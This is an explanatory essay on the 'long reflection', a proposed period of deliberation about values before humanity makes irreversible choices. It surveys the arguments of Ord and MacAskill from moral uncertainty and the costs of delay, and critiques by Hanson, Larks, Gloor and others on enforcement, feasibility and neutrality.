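# The long reflection: deliberating about values before making irreversible choices

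## What the long reflection is and the argument for it from moral uncertainty

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or longer, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking any step that permanently fixes its future. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea at Oxford from 2018 onwards. Both helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, and both hold that the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter enormously. The period would begin only once catastrophe had become very unlikely. Anyone could join the discussion, and many people could get on with other things. But nobody would yet settle other star systems, remake the human species or otherwise commit later generations to one view of a good future.

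In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) proposes a three-phase strategy for humanity, with the long reflection as the second phase. In the first, humanity would reach existential security, Ord's term for a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse without recovery or a permanent worldwide tyranny would also count. In the third phase, humanity would work to achieve its potential by carrying out what it had decided on during the long reflection.

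"Low" here has to mean low over the whole future, not just one century. A steady risk of 1% per century would give civilisation only about 100 more centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%.

In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord defended the order of the phases. He argued that if humanity could act as a single agent, it would put out the fires first, then install alarms and sprinklers, then think about how to use what it has, and only then use it. In his view, only the work on security is urgent, and later generations can take up the rest. Koehler raised the case of a humanity that survives but then chooses badly. Ord calls this a failure to achieve our potential, and the long reflection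 is his safeguard against it. He does not class it as an existential catastrophe, because there is no moment at which the potential disappears.

### Origin and suggested lengths

MacAskill set out the idea in a January 2018 interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He argued that people with different values want different futures, so they have no common goal to coordinate on, but they might all support a period for finding out which future is best. He imagined a world with almost no risk of extinction and far more intelligence and technology than today, in which perhaps 10 billion people would debate the question for 10,000 years.

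In September of the same year, MacAskill gave a longer figure, perhaps a million years, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), a podcast mainly about the values of AI systems. He added that he thought history was very unlikely to go this way.

In February 2019, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues made the idea a question for academic research in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, a plan of work for an Oxford institute that studies how to do the most good. They described a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" and asked whether humanity's situation warrants one and how anyone would implement it. On the day Ord's book came out in Britain, MichaelA searched for public sources on the idea and found very few (*Quotes about the long reflection*, 2020). In Chapter 7 of the book, Ord made the idea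 part of a general strategy.

Ord's figure is the shortest. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* quotes it as "centuries (or more)" and gives MacAskill's as a million years, so the proposals differ by a factor of several thousand. None of them is based on an estimate of how long moral inquiry takes. MacAskill reasons from how much time humanity can spare. He compared humanity's choice to a person choosing a career. Wiblin suggested that a career deserves at least a few minutes' thought, and MacAskill replied that a few minutes would be tens of thousands of years on the scale of civilisation.

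That comparison depends on how long the future is. Five minutes is about one part in 8 million of an eighty-year life. Ten thousand years is the same share of a future of some 80 billion years, but if humanity had only the billion years that the Earth may have left, the same share would be about 120 years. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt, who doubts that reflection will be a distinct period. It could instead continue into the far future and take up new questions as they arise.

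### The argument

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right, and having to act while giving some credence to several. MacAskill's model for handling it comes from ordinary decisions under risk. Somebody offers you a beer that is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to be poisoned. You refuse, because death is far more than a hundred times as bad as the beer is good. He thinks people should treat moral views in the same way, and complains that philosophers behave more like football fans, who pick a side and act as if it had already won. Where p₁, p₂ and so on are a person's credences in rival moral views, and V₁(A), V₂(A) and so on are the values those views assign to an action A, the person should choose the action with the highest total:

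p₁V₁(A) + p₂V₂(A) + …

The formula needs a common scale for all the views, but it is unclear whether the choice to kill one person to save five matters more under a view that requires the killing or under one that forbids it. Extreme views can also dominate the sum. If someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to the view that lying is infinitely wrong, the formula rules out a lie that would save a hundred lives. MacAskill would leave such problems, where possible, to the people of the long reflection, who would have time for them. The case for waiting requires only that a wide range of views favour learning more before acting, so it can be made before these problems are solved.

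Two more terms complete the argument. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open because one may later know better how to make it. Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or a course of action so firmly that later generations cannot change them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*, MacAskill gave spreading to the stars as an example of a drastic lock-in. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

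1. Past societies held terrible moral views with great confidence, and so did some of their most careful thinkers.
2. Present societies are probably making mistakes of the same size.
3. Moral inquiry can find such mistakes and correct them.
4. Some of the choices ahead are irreversible.
5. Delay costs little beside the length of the future.
6. So humanity should put off the irreversible choices and use the time for inquiry.

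MacAskill's main example of confident error is Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious and in many ways ahead of his time, yet defended slavery as necessary for some people to have good things in life. MacAskill adds that Kant ranked the races by moral worth and saw no place for women in civil society. A relativist could object that Aristotle made no mistake, because "right" means only what a society approves of. MacAskill replies that if someone had asked a few centuries ago what society wants, the answer would have reflected the wishes of white men. Few relativists today would be content to build a future on that answer.

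Anyone who accepts all this about the past but still thinks today's morality is more or less right has to explain why this generation is the exception, since earlier ones felt just as sure.

The claim that inquiry makes progress is harder to defend. MacAskill points to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who argued for women's suffrage and the humane treatment of animals long before most people agreed, though he concedes that their views on colonialism were poor. Two philosophers are a small sample, and the test is somewhat circular, since Bentham looks right by the standards of people whose opinions were partly shaped by his. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raised the worry that if moral change is a random walk and the modern world has been lucky, a thousand years of further change could well undo the gains. MacAskill agreed that present values are better than those history would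 be likely to produce if it were rerun, and named the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy as things that might not have happened. He denied that the process is random, because many forces act on what people believe. But if he is right that present values are better than average, waiting without direction would risk making them worse, so a lot depends on how people spend the time.

This premise is still weaker than assuming moral convergence, meaning that people who start with different values would come to agree if they reflected well. Inquiry could expose many errors even among people who never agreed.

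Nihilists must also reject the premise, because they hold that no moral claim is true and so there is nothing to find. MacAskill has about 50% credence in nihilism but sets it aside. He argues that if nothing matters, people lose nothing by acting as though something does, so they should base their choices on the views on which something matters. He admits that this reasoning is harder to make precise than it looks.

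Ord gave examples of these choices in an interview with Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. They include how humanity should govern a growing number of planets, whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common or may change in different directions over millions of years, and whether scattered civilisations need a constitution to stop them from destroying one another. Someone who expects later generations to be able to reverse any of these decisions has no reason to delay them. Ord says only that revision may well be impossible, but that is enough for the argument if the stakes are large and people can in practice hold back from such steps. Whether they can is a separate question.

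### What waiting costs

The remaining premise concerns cost, and a small model helps to test it. The model is only an illustration. Suppose that humanity can act now or reflect for T years and then act. Reflection pays if

(1 + g)(1 − r)^T (1 − f)^T > 1

Here g is the proportional gain from choosing better, r is the yearly risk of catastrophe while humanity waits, and f is the share of reachable resources humanity loses each year. The model assumes that acting immediately would end the risk r.

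Ord's work supplies a value for f. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, studies the limits that physics sets on what a civilisation could ever observe or affect. The region that humanity could in principle still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, and it shrinks because the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year, which comes to roughly four galaxies. For the three lengths below, with 500 years standing in for Ord's "centuries", the gain g would have to exceed these values:

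| Length of the reflection | Lost galaxies alone | With a risk of 1 in a million a year | With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.00001% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1% | 172% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 172% | a future about 10⁴³ times as good |

A gain of 172% means a future about 2.7 times as good as the one humanity would get by acting now. The galaxies lost by waiting hardly matter in any row. Even if the risk of catastrophe is only one in a million a year, the expected loss from it is 5,000 times the loss from the shrinking of the reachable universe. The two would be equal only at a risk of one in five billion a year. MacAskill's remark that 10,000 years is nothing beside billions is therefore true of resources but has little bearing on the risk of catastrophe.

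Whether the required gains are plausible depends on how much better a well-chosen future could be. Since g is an expected gain, 1% could mean one chance in a hundred of doubling the value of the future, a requirement that seems easy to meet. A gain of 172% is harder to reach, since it would take something like a 17% chance of a future eleven times as good. MacAskill might accept even that. He told the Future of Life Institute that the best possible universe is plausibly far better than an extremely good one, and that small differences between moral views could grow into very different goals once technology no longer limits what people can do. His example was the difference between maximising pleasant experience and maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which recommend much the same things today. If reflection made people's values worse, g would be negative and no wait would be worthwhile.

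The assumption that acting at once ends the risk favours haste. If settlers carried their dangers with them, both options would share much of the risk, and waiting would add less risk than the table suggests. A constant r also describes existential security poorly. If the risk instead follows the schedule described above, starting at 1% in the first century and falling by a tenth in each later century, the required gain is about 10.5%. That figure is practically the same whether the wait lasts 10,000 years or a million, because nearly all the danger comes in the first few thousand years.

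The result is quite different at the level of risk Ord estimated in 2020, when he put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century for 10,000 years, reflection would have to make the future about 83 million times as good to justify the delay. The premise that delay sacrifices little expected value therefore holds only after existential security is reached, and even then a million years of reflection requires a much safer world than a few centuries do.

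### Who would use the option

Keeping options open is valuable only if someone later uses them well. Greaves and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the standard advice to delay an irreversible decision until better information arrives assumes that the same person, or someone with the same aims, will decide later. This assumption may fail between generations, because descendants may know more and care about different things. Greaves and colleagues asked how likely the eventual decision-makers are to be people we would now be happy to defer to, and whether institutions could bind them to use their better knowledge to carry out our aims.

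Lukas Gloor turned this worry into an objection in his 2018 *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which MichaelA quotes at length. Gloor was discussing moral views that in practice give priority to preventing very bad outcomes, especially suffering on a vast scale. Someone drawn to such a view might doubt that humanity's survival is good. The usual reply is that if humanity survives, our descendants can still decide not to settle space, or to do so with great care, if they conclude after long thought that preventing suffering comes first. Some people had argued that even a credence of 1% to 20% in more hopeful moral views was therefore enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

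Gloor replies that this plan acts on the concern for suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". A future controlled by thoughtful altruists open to changing their minds has already avoided most of what could go wrong. He expects most future suffering to come from futures where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. Nobody holds a long reflection in those futures, so the option has no value. Winston Oswald-Drummond made the same point in the title of a 2023 post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*.

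Suppose careful people end up in control of one surviving future in ten, and these futures would contain only 2% of all expected suffering even without further reflection. A perfect long reflection could then prevent at most that 2%. These numbers are invented and the real ones are unknown, but MacAskill's own opinion that a long reflection is very unlikely supports Gloor's argument.

Even if the objection is right, careful people in charge would still do better to inquire before acting. But it weakens the argument that survival is the main priority because humanity might one day reflect. Someone who accepts the objection has reason to work on who will be in control and how they will decide, and to reduce the worst risks now, since it may be too late to do so later.

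Gloor gives three reasons for keeping some weight on option value. First, some risk of very bad outcomes will remain after a long reflection, and people who have reflected can reduce it. Second, our descendants will know more about the world, and new findings on hard theoretical questions, such as how to compare outcomes of infinite value, could change their assessment. They might learn, for instance, that failing to act carries a greater risk of very bad outcomes than people now think. Third, if many people came to hold the more hopeful moral views after long reflection, that might be a sign that the future contains more of what those views value than it now appears to. Together, he thinks, these reasons raise the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though a small credence in the hopeful views is still not enough to make it the top priority.

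## Keeping irreversible choices open: what it requires and whether it is feasible

The argument for waiting depends on humanity being able to avoid irreversible steps for centuries while the rest of life carries on. Ord asks for less restraint than the name "long reflection" suggests. In passages of *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, he writes that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold". He compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for several centuries across many fields.

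Humanity could take large steps before finishing the reflection. Ord thinks it essential only that people be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold step that could lock in much of the future. As MichaelA reads it, they could still do anything they were already very confident was good, and anything relatively minor. Ord thinks humanity could deliberate about settling other galaxies for longer than the centuries he suggests in general, because those galaxies would take millions of years to reach. He also allows that a few ethical questions may be too urgent to wait for existential security, and he would have people address those while still working towards it.

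It is less clear which steps count as bold. Ord's examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people take on a wide variety of new biological forms. MacAskill told Wiblin in 2018 that he would hold off from moving to the stars but would welcome changes that look good on almost any moral view, and his first example was higher IQs. MacAskill's principle would seem to allow parents to raise their children's IQ by editing embryos, but under Ord's list they would have to wait. Neither says who would settle such a case or how much confidence would be enough.

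### Who could settle the stars alone

Settling other star systems is the standard example of a step to delay, and physics makes a delay hard to enforce. Settlement could begin with a von Neumann probe, a machine that would travel to another star, build copies of itself from local material and send those on. Nobody can build one yet, but whoever launched the first would need no further help from Earth. If each probe built two more, the thirty-seventh generation would number about 137 billion, more than the hundred billion or so stars in the Milky Way. A probe would be almost impossible to catch after launch. At half the speed of light it would reach the nearest star in under nine years, so a government that took ten years to discover the launch would be too late to stop it from arriving.

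A state could act alone, and perhaps a company or a rich sect could too. *Book review*, a 2022 post on the Bayesian Investor blog about MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, points out that it is hard to predict how small a probe could be. Governments would therefore have to regulate anything that looked like space travel as strictly as the United States regulates nuclear power.

They would also have to succeed every time. If a thousand groups could launch a probe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one launch would be about 40% over 500 years. Over 10,000 years, the expected number of launches would be ten. To keep the chance of any launch below 10% for 10,000 years, each group's yearly chance would have to fall to about one in a hundred million. I would not trust any existing institution to achieve that.

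In 2020, a reader called Sanjay asked MichaelA what would stop people from acting unilaterally. Sanjay suggested that a totalitarian world government could, but assumed that nobody intended one. MichaelA replied that probably nobody has a detailed answer, but that preventing unilateral action is roughly equivalent to keeping the yearly risk of existential catastrophe very low. A humanity that had reached the long reflection would already have solved much of the problem of keeping that risk low, so it would probably have some decent ideas about preventing unilateral action too.

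That is a fair point about detection, since inspectors who can find a secret weapons laboratory can probably find a secret launch site. It is weaker on motive, because almost everyone wants to prevent a pandemic, whereas many people may want to settle space and some will think it wrong to wait. The inspectors would be stopping people from doing what the rest of humanity might later decide was good.

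Andrew Kao, in a comment on the EA Forum, doubts that space settlement needs to wait. Travellers would spend thousands of years or more in transit and could reflect on the way. If they concluded that settlement was bad, they could turn back or, in the worst case, destroy themselves. But the people who left first would probably be those least inclined to change their minds, and an uncrewed probe would have nobody aboard to reflect. Crews on different ships could also reach different conclusions, and nobody could hold them to a common decision.

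### Locking in the rule against lock-in

Any rule strong enough to prevent such launches for centuries would also bind later generations. Ord discusses this difficulty in his endnotes. He suggests that humanity might adopt "the guiding principle of minimising lock-in", but observes that some options destroy others. Deliberate extinction is the clearest example, since it would leave nobody to make choices. One might conclude that humanity should lock in only the principle of minimising lock-in.

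Ord calls that principle elegant and reasonable but thinks it can probably be improved. Humanity could delay its ability to choose the dangerous options, or require a large supermajority for them, as parties to constitutions and contracts often do. Either measure would guard against extinction by accident while still allowing for the unlikely discovery that extinction would be for the best. Humanity could similarly commit to avoiding existential catastrophe by adopting a strict budget for total risk across all future centuries, but Ord also offers a softer commitment that later generations could overturn with great difficulty.

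A high bar for permission seems right to me, because a wrong permission may be permanent, while a wrong refusal can be reversed at the next vote. The drawback is that it gives minorities a veto. Three quarters of the American states must ratify a constitutional amendment, so thirteen of the fifty can block one. With a 90% rule, just over a tenth of humanity could keep everyone else at home indefinitely.

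A constitution also restrains only those who obey it or can be forced to. In *The Precipice*, Ord guesses that existential security needs only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to keep actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He is wary of a world government with a single point of control, because it could become a global tyranny or lock in bad values. But enforcing a long reflection might require much more than his minimum, and the best-known criticism of the idea centres on this problem.

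### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, attacked the idea of a long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (October 2021). His argument starts from how societies ordinarily change. People make many small, local choices, which are often correlated because people share expectations and desires and respond to one another. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive, even where it is possible in principle. Cars are an example, though not one Hanson uses. No one decided that cities should depend on cars, but millions of households bought one, employers and shops moved to suit drivers, and undoing the result would now mean rebuilding much of the developed world.

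If irreversible change usually happens this way, a society that wants to prevent it for centuries has to control a vast number of ordinary decisions. Hanson argues that this would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics. Such coordination would amount to a world government, even if its founders called it something else.

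He then argues that people living under it would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and that many would come to think such a world proper or even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block the end, and the regime might continue forever. In that case, the supermajority requirement that Ord proposes as a safeguard would produce the kind of irreversible outcome it was meant to prevent. Stocker (2020) had raised a similar worry a year earlier in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asking why a humanity able to keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

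Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think harder about especially important actions. He guesses that the idea's supporters do not talk enough to social scientists.

Some effective altruists who discussed the post replied that the alternatives are worse. They would prefer even an endless reflection to the future described in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulated human minds run on computers and compete fiercely in the economy. Hanson answered that such a future contains a great deal he values, probably more than today's world does, and that he would prefer it to an eternal reflection. Part of the dispute is therefore about values. But Hanson also doubted that whatever constraints people agreed on after a century of reflection would improve matters, and that doubt does not depend on his valuing a future of emulated minds.

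Another reply was that people could tolerate a static society better than Hanson supposes, because most of human history was nearly static. That may be true, but it makes his last step more likely, because people who are comfortable in a static society have little reason to end it.

I think the most useful reply distinguishes changes that are hard to reverse from changes that nobody could ever reverse. A long reflection could allow the first kind and rule out only the second. But reversibility comes in degrees. If a change counts as reversible no matter how hard it would be to undo, then hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, and the rule would permit most of what Ord wants to delay.

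### Ord's answer of 2026

Ord replied to Hanson in 2026, in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI. Ord called Hanson's target a "straw man". He wrote that neither he nor MacAskill had ever proposed banning all new technologies and choices until someone proved them safe or the reflection ended. They had in mind radical steps, such as building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field) or spreading humanity throughout the galaxy. Society would delay such a step until it could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or until it found a safer version. It could then adopt whatever it judged worth having while the reflection continued.

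The published record mostly supports Ord. His remark that life and progress would continue was in print a year and a half before Hanson wrote. MacAskill's early description of the period, in which people do not "really do anything" about the stars, is partly to blame, because a reader could easily take it to mean a world at a standstill.

Much of the objection does not apply to the narrower reading. If a radical step is a single event, such as launching a probe, a society can forbid it without restricting people's ordinary choices. Inspectors would need access to rockets and perhaps factories, but they would not need to monitor schools, marriages or markets. Fashions, laws and religions would keep changing, so people would have no static world to grow attached to. If humanity decided on each step separately, there would also be no single regime for a minority to prolong, though a minority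 could still block a particular step indefinitely.

However, Hanson's premise about small choices still holds, because some radical changes can happen without anyone making a large decision. One example is genetic improvement, which is on Ord's own list. Suppose that parents in each generation choose embryos so that the average of some trait rises by a fifth of a standard deviation, a shift that few people would notice. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, the average would have risen by four standard deviations, and a typical person would have a level of the trait that only about one in 30,000 had at the start. To prevent such a change, a government would have to interfere in the decisions of ordinary families, which is the kind of intrusion Hanson warned about.

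Self-interest makes such cases even harder. One participant in the 2021 discussion doubted that any society could pay for research on Alzheimer's disease and also forbid, for thousands of years, every treatment that extended life past 120. People will not accept a ban on medicine that would save their parents, though they may accept one on interstellar probes that offer them nothing personally.

In the same exchange, Ord said he would expect the traps in a long reflection to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. But noticing a slow change is of little use unless someone can stop it. Ord was also wary of giving the process a formal structure, because that could make it more likely to get stuck. This is consistent with his earlier proposal of delays and supermajorities only if the formal rules govern the dangerous steps and leave the discussion itself free.

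Hanson's argument shows that restraint is feasible for a short list of steps that are separate, visible and of little benefit to individuals, but becomes oppressive as the list grows. The Amish offer a different model, which *Book review* describes as vaguely resembling a long reflection under an approximately anarchist form of government. Their way of life avoids many risks but makes progress much slower. However, the Amish can live this way without restricting their neighbours, whereas a rule against launching probes fails if one neighbour ignores it.

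The same review reports, based on private conversations, that the smartest advocates of a long reflection expect a single AI to take over the world. On that view, the reflection would add little avoidable harm, since central control would exist with or without it. The reviewer does not consider this the default outcome, and MacAskill does not think it is inevitable.

### Whether security can come first

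Stocker raised a problem that would remain even if enforcement were easy. Ord's plan puts existential security before the long reflection, but Stocker doubts that humanity could remove the risks without making momentous, irreversible decisions, because doing so would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or one dominant power. According to the EA Forum Wiki's fuller version of the objection, removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, the very questions the reflection is meant to discuss. If making humanity safer always closes off some options, it makes little sense to treat existential security and the long reflection as successive stages.

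Someone could argue for settling other stars early on safety grounds alone, because humanity might survive a disaster if it were spread over many stars that it would not survive if it were confined to one. But leaving early would end any chance of deciding together whether to leave.

Dai argued that existential security may be out of reach until humanity has corrected most of its own flaws, since a flawed humanity could lead the process astray or end it too soon. In 2026 Ord conceded that a plan of first eliminating every trap and then reflecting is "a simplification", but he still thought that order was "roughly right".

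The concession does little to weaken his position, because his test for bold steps never depended on the phases. The test can also be applied to safety measures, some of which are much harder to undo than others. Countries can leave an inspection treaty, for example, but may be unable to leave a world state that controls every army. If two measures give similar protection, the one that later generations could more easily abandon does better on the test.

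The choice is harder when the more binding measure is also the safer one. Suppose, for illustration, that each century under a treaty carries a 6% risk of catastrophe and a 0.5% risk of permanent tyranny. A world state cuts the risk of catastrophe to 2% per century but has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny when it is founded, and none after that. Over one century the treaty is slightly better, with a total risk of about 6.5% against 6.9%. Over two centuries the world state is better, with 8.8% against 12.5%, because most of its risk comes at its founding, while the treaty's recurs every century. The longer humanity plans to reflect, the stronger the case for founding a world state at the start, even though it would be harder to undo than a treaty.

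## How the deliberation would work and whether it is neutral between values

Ord and MacAskill have described two ways of carrying out the deliberation. One is a worldwide argument, open to everyone, about what is valuable. The other, which MacAskill set out in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), relies less on argument and more on many societies trying out different ways of living.

### A worldwide argument

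In episode 72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in 2020, Koehler asked Ord whether the debate would simply look like politics, since the biggest public conversation about how the world should be is now political and often tribal. Ord agreed that political discourse is very poor. Politics tends to end in a truce that reflects who was powerful at the time, whereas he wants a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, though he expected fights along the way.

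Ord's hope rests mainly on timing. Moral philosophers, novelists and public intellectuals already discuss ideal futures, and hardly anyone fights over what they say, because nobody can yet carry it out. Ord expects the fighting to start once people realise they can bring such futures about, but he thinks there will be a quieter period for careful thought before then. This argument is more convincing for the beginning of a long reflection than for its end. If the process is meant to end with a decision about what to do with the galaxies, every faction has more reason to campaign as the decision gets closer.

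### The morally exploratory world

MacAskill's second design, which he calls a morally exploratory world, is meant to make progress without requiring everyone to argue well. Societies would differ in their cultures and institutions, and people could compare the results. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of the book, lists the main parts: free speech, so that better ideas can spread; fairly free migration, so that people can leave societies they dislike; and perhaps charter cities, which can test new laws of their own. MacAskill adds norms against lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, above all for people in power. Over time, he hopes, "cultural evolution guides us towards morally better views and societies".

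That hope depends on which societies grow. A society can also spread by conquering its neighbours, having more children or getting richer faster, and MacAskill denies that spreading in these ways shows that a society is morally better. He would therefore stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to dominate the rest, possibly through international rules that limit countries' populations.

In Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser complains that MacAskill reduces political experiment to cultural and intellectual diversity. The only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China, and he passes over the massacre at Tiananmen Square. Schliesser accepts that the world needs peaceful moral reformers but denies that it needs only them. His view has some historical support,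 since ending slavery took a revolution in Haiti and a civil war in the United States. A design in which better views win by attracting people would also do little for those whose rulers will not let them leave.

### Larks's critique

Larks, a writer on the EA Forum, argued in 2022 that a long reflection could make people worse at thinking. In the past, badly mistaken beliefs left tribes unable to hunt, made armies lose and bankrupted firms. If humanity removes war, growth and expansion, ideas will still compete, but more of them will succeed because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or punish those who disagree. Larks thinks this has already happened in universities, where academics lose little by shutting out dissenters, and much less in business, where hiring people for their opinions costs money. Without growth, one person can gain only at another's expense, so people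 would turn to political manoeuvring and use moral arguments as propaganda. A ban on lying would not stop researchers from rerunning an analysis until it gave the approved answer.

People learn little about morality from competition, however. Sugar planters who misjudged the market went bankrupt, but planters got rich despite being wrong about slavery. Larks anticipates this objection and replies that practical work trains habits, such as following a chain of logic, that people can then use in moral philosophy. That is a good reason for engineers and traders to keep working during the reflection, but they could do so in a slow-growing economy.

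Larks also attacks a stricter proposal than the one Ord and MacAskill have defended. Larks concedes that the book does not clearly forbid growth, but assumes that it does because this is a natural reading that later generations might adopt. Ord had already written that progress in most areas would continue. That answer is enough for a reflection lasting centuries, because output growing at 2% a year would be about 20,000 times as large after 500 years, and the Sun gives off far more energy than such an economy would need. After 10,000 years, output would have grown by a factor of 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a civilisation that settles space could not grow that much, since it cannot expand faster than light, so any society that lasts long enough will have to learn to think well without rapid growth.

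The objections to using migration as evidence are stronger. Larks agrees that people's choice of where to live is more credible evidence than what they say, but it can still mislead. Suppose one society raises many children and another raises none but is very slightly more pleasant for adults. People move from the first to the second, which therefore looks better, although it would die out without the first. A society that is good at extorting money from its neighbours might also attract migrants.

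A population cap would make the test worse, because it would close a country's borders just when many people had shown they preferred it. MacAskill compares the cap to antitrust law, but Larks points out that antitrust law lets a firm become a monopoly by being better and forbids only unfair methods. People might also rush to move before a country filled up. Officials could count applications instead of arrivals, but migration is good evidence only because moving is hard, and applying would be much easier. Limits on armies would address conquest more directly, but someone would have to enforce those too, which brings back the problem of world government.

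### Whether the procedure is neutral

MacAskill expects people with very different values to support a long reflection in which humanity commits itself only to what looks good on nearly any moral view. This rule limits what people do during the reflection. They would also have to decide how to reflect, and Gloor argues that those decisions affect the result.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines a person with unlimited time, a comfortable place to think, a superintelligent adviser and the means to run experiments on simulated copies of themselves. Even in these conditions, the person has to make many judgement calls. Thinking alone for years could distort their views, but any companions they invite will influence them, partly through affection and the wish to impress. They must decide whether to trust an enhanced version of themselves. Freedom from competition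 might make their thinking purer, or it might let them drift towards extreme values they could never live by. The AI adviser cannot be completely neutral, because nobody can do philosophy without some method, and its choice of words will make some arguments more attractive. Some arguments may also persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind.

The order of arguments matters too. Gloor mentions a model in which people become more attached to their principles each time they bring them into balance with everything else they believe. Take a woman who is undecided between two views about population. On the total view, the best future contains the largest sum of wellbeing, and on the average view it has the most wellbeing per person. She is going to hear one argument against each:

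- The total view prefers a vast population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose members flourish.
- The average view can prefer adding one person in agony to adding a crowd of people whose lives are good but slightly below average.

Suppose that whichever argument she hears first shifts her odds by a factor of four against the view it criticises. She then becomes attached to the view she favours, so the second argument shifts her odds by only a factor of two. If she hears the case against the total view first, she goes to 4 to 1 in favour of the average view and then back to 2 to 1. In the opposite order, she ends at 2 to 1 in favour of the total view. Without the attachment, she would end at even odds in either order. The numbers are invented, but the future she would want depends heavily on which view she ends up favouring. On the total view, she would want to fill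 the galaxies with happy people, while on the average view she would see no gain in adding people no happier than those already alive.

A society could look for such effects by giving different groups the same arguments in different orders. If the groups reached different conclusions, people would know that the order mattered but not which order was best.

Gloor is writing about one person's reflection, and some of the problems, such as loneliness, shrink when billions take part. But the question of who takes part becomes harder, even if nobody is excluded. Suppose a community starts as one person in a thousand and grows 0.1% a year faster than the rest of humanity. After 10,000 years, it would make up about 96% of the population. If its children kept its values, it would dominate the discussion without having persuaded anyone.

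### Settled convictions and urgent suffering

Some people do not regard their values as an open question. Gloor calls their approach to reflection conservative because they guard certain convictions and reason from them, whereas open-minded reflectors try to learn as much as possible before committing. Gloor thinks neither approach is best for everyone. A person who knows the alternatives well may reasonably hold on to a conviction, especially if they fear that a long and strange process would make them lose it for bad reasons.

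Such people may be the majority. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from MacAskill's research organisation, Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find open-ended reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealised self as an unwelcome stranger. Many might accept only limited reflection that takes for granted, for example, their religion, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Hearing the arguments might not help, since MacAskill and Moorhouse compare explaining them to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

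A long reflection favours people who are uncertain about their values. A devout believer could take part without giving up any beliefs, but someone already sure how humanity should use the stars would expect to learn nothing from the delay, and would have to put up with it so that others could make up their minds. Such a person would need another reason to support the reflection, such as the fear that a rival would otherwise act first.

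A different problem is that some people think present suffering cannot wait. MacAskill said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the long reflection would come after scarcity and today's urgent problems had ended. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he did not want people to stop working on short-term ways of helping others. Neither answer covers suffering whose importance is disputed. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. At that rate, they would slaughter more than 35 trillion during 500 years of reflection. Many people would oppose abolition, so a rule of doing only what nearly every view approves would leave the farms open. Anyone who thinks the animals' suffering is terrible would see that default as a moral decision against the animals. Ord's allowance for questions too urgent to wait could cover factory farming, but somebody would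 first have to decide that it was urgent.

Even ending all urgent suffering first would not make the process neutral. Gloor notes that many altruists form their values out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. People who grew up without urgent causes might be less likely to devote their lives to relieving suffering. Gloor does not consider this good or bad in itself, but it could change how much weight they gave to suffering when deciding what to do with the galaxies.

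### Discovery or construction

How much these influences matter depends on what the reflection is meant to find. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a long reflection is an attempt to discover those truths, and any effect that the order of arguments has on its conclusions is an error. Agreement between groups that started with very different views would be some evidence that they had found the truth.

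Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, but many of them still think people can be wrong about what to value. One popular explanation is that something is valuable for you if an idealised version of you, better informed and more reflective, would value it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had found this view attractive, examines it in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). The difficulty is specifying the idealisation.

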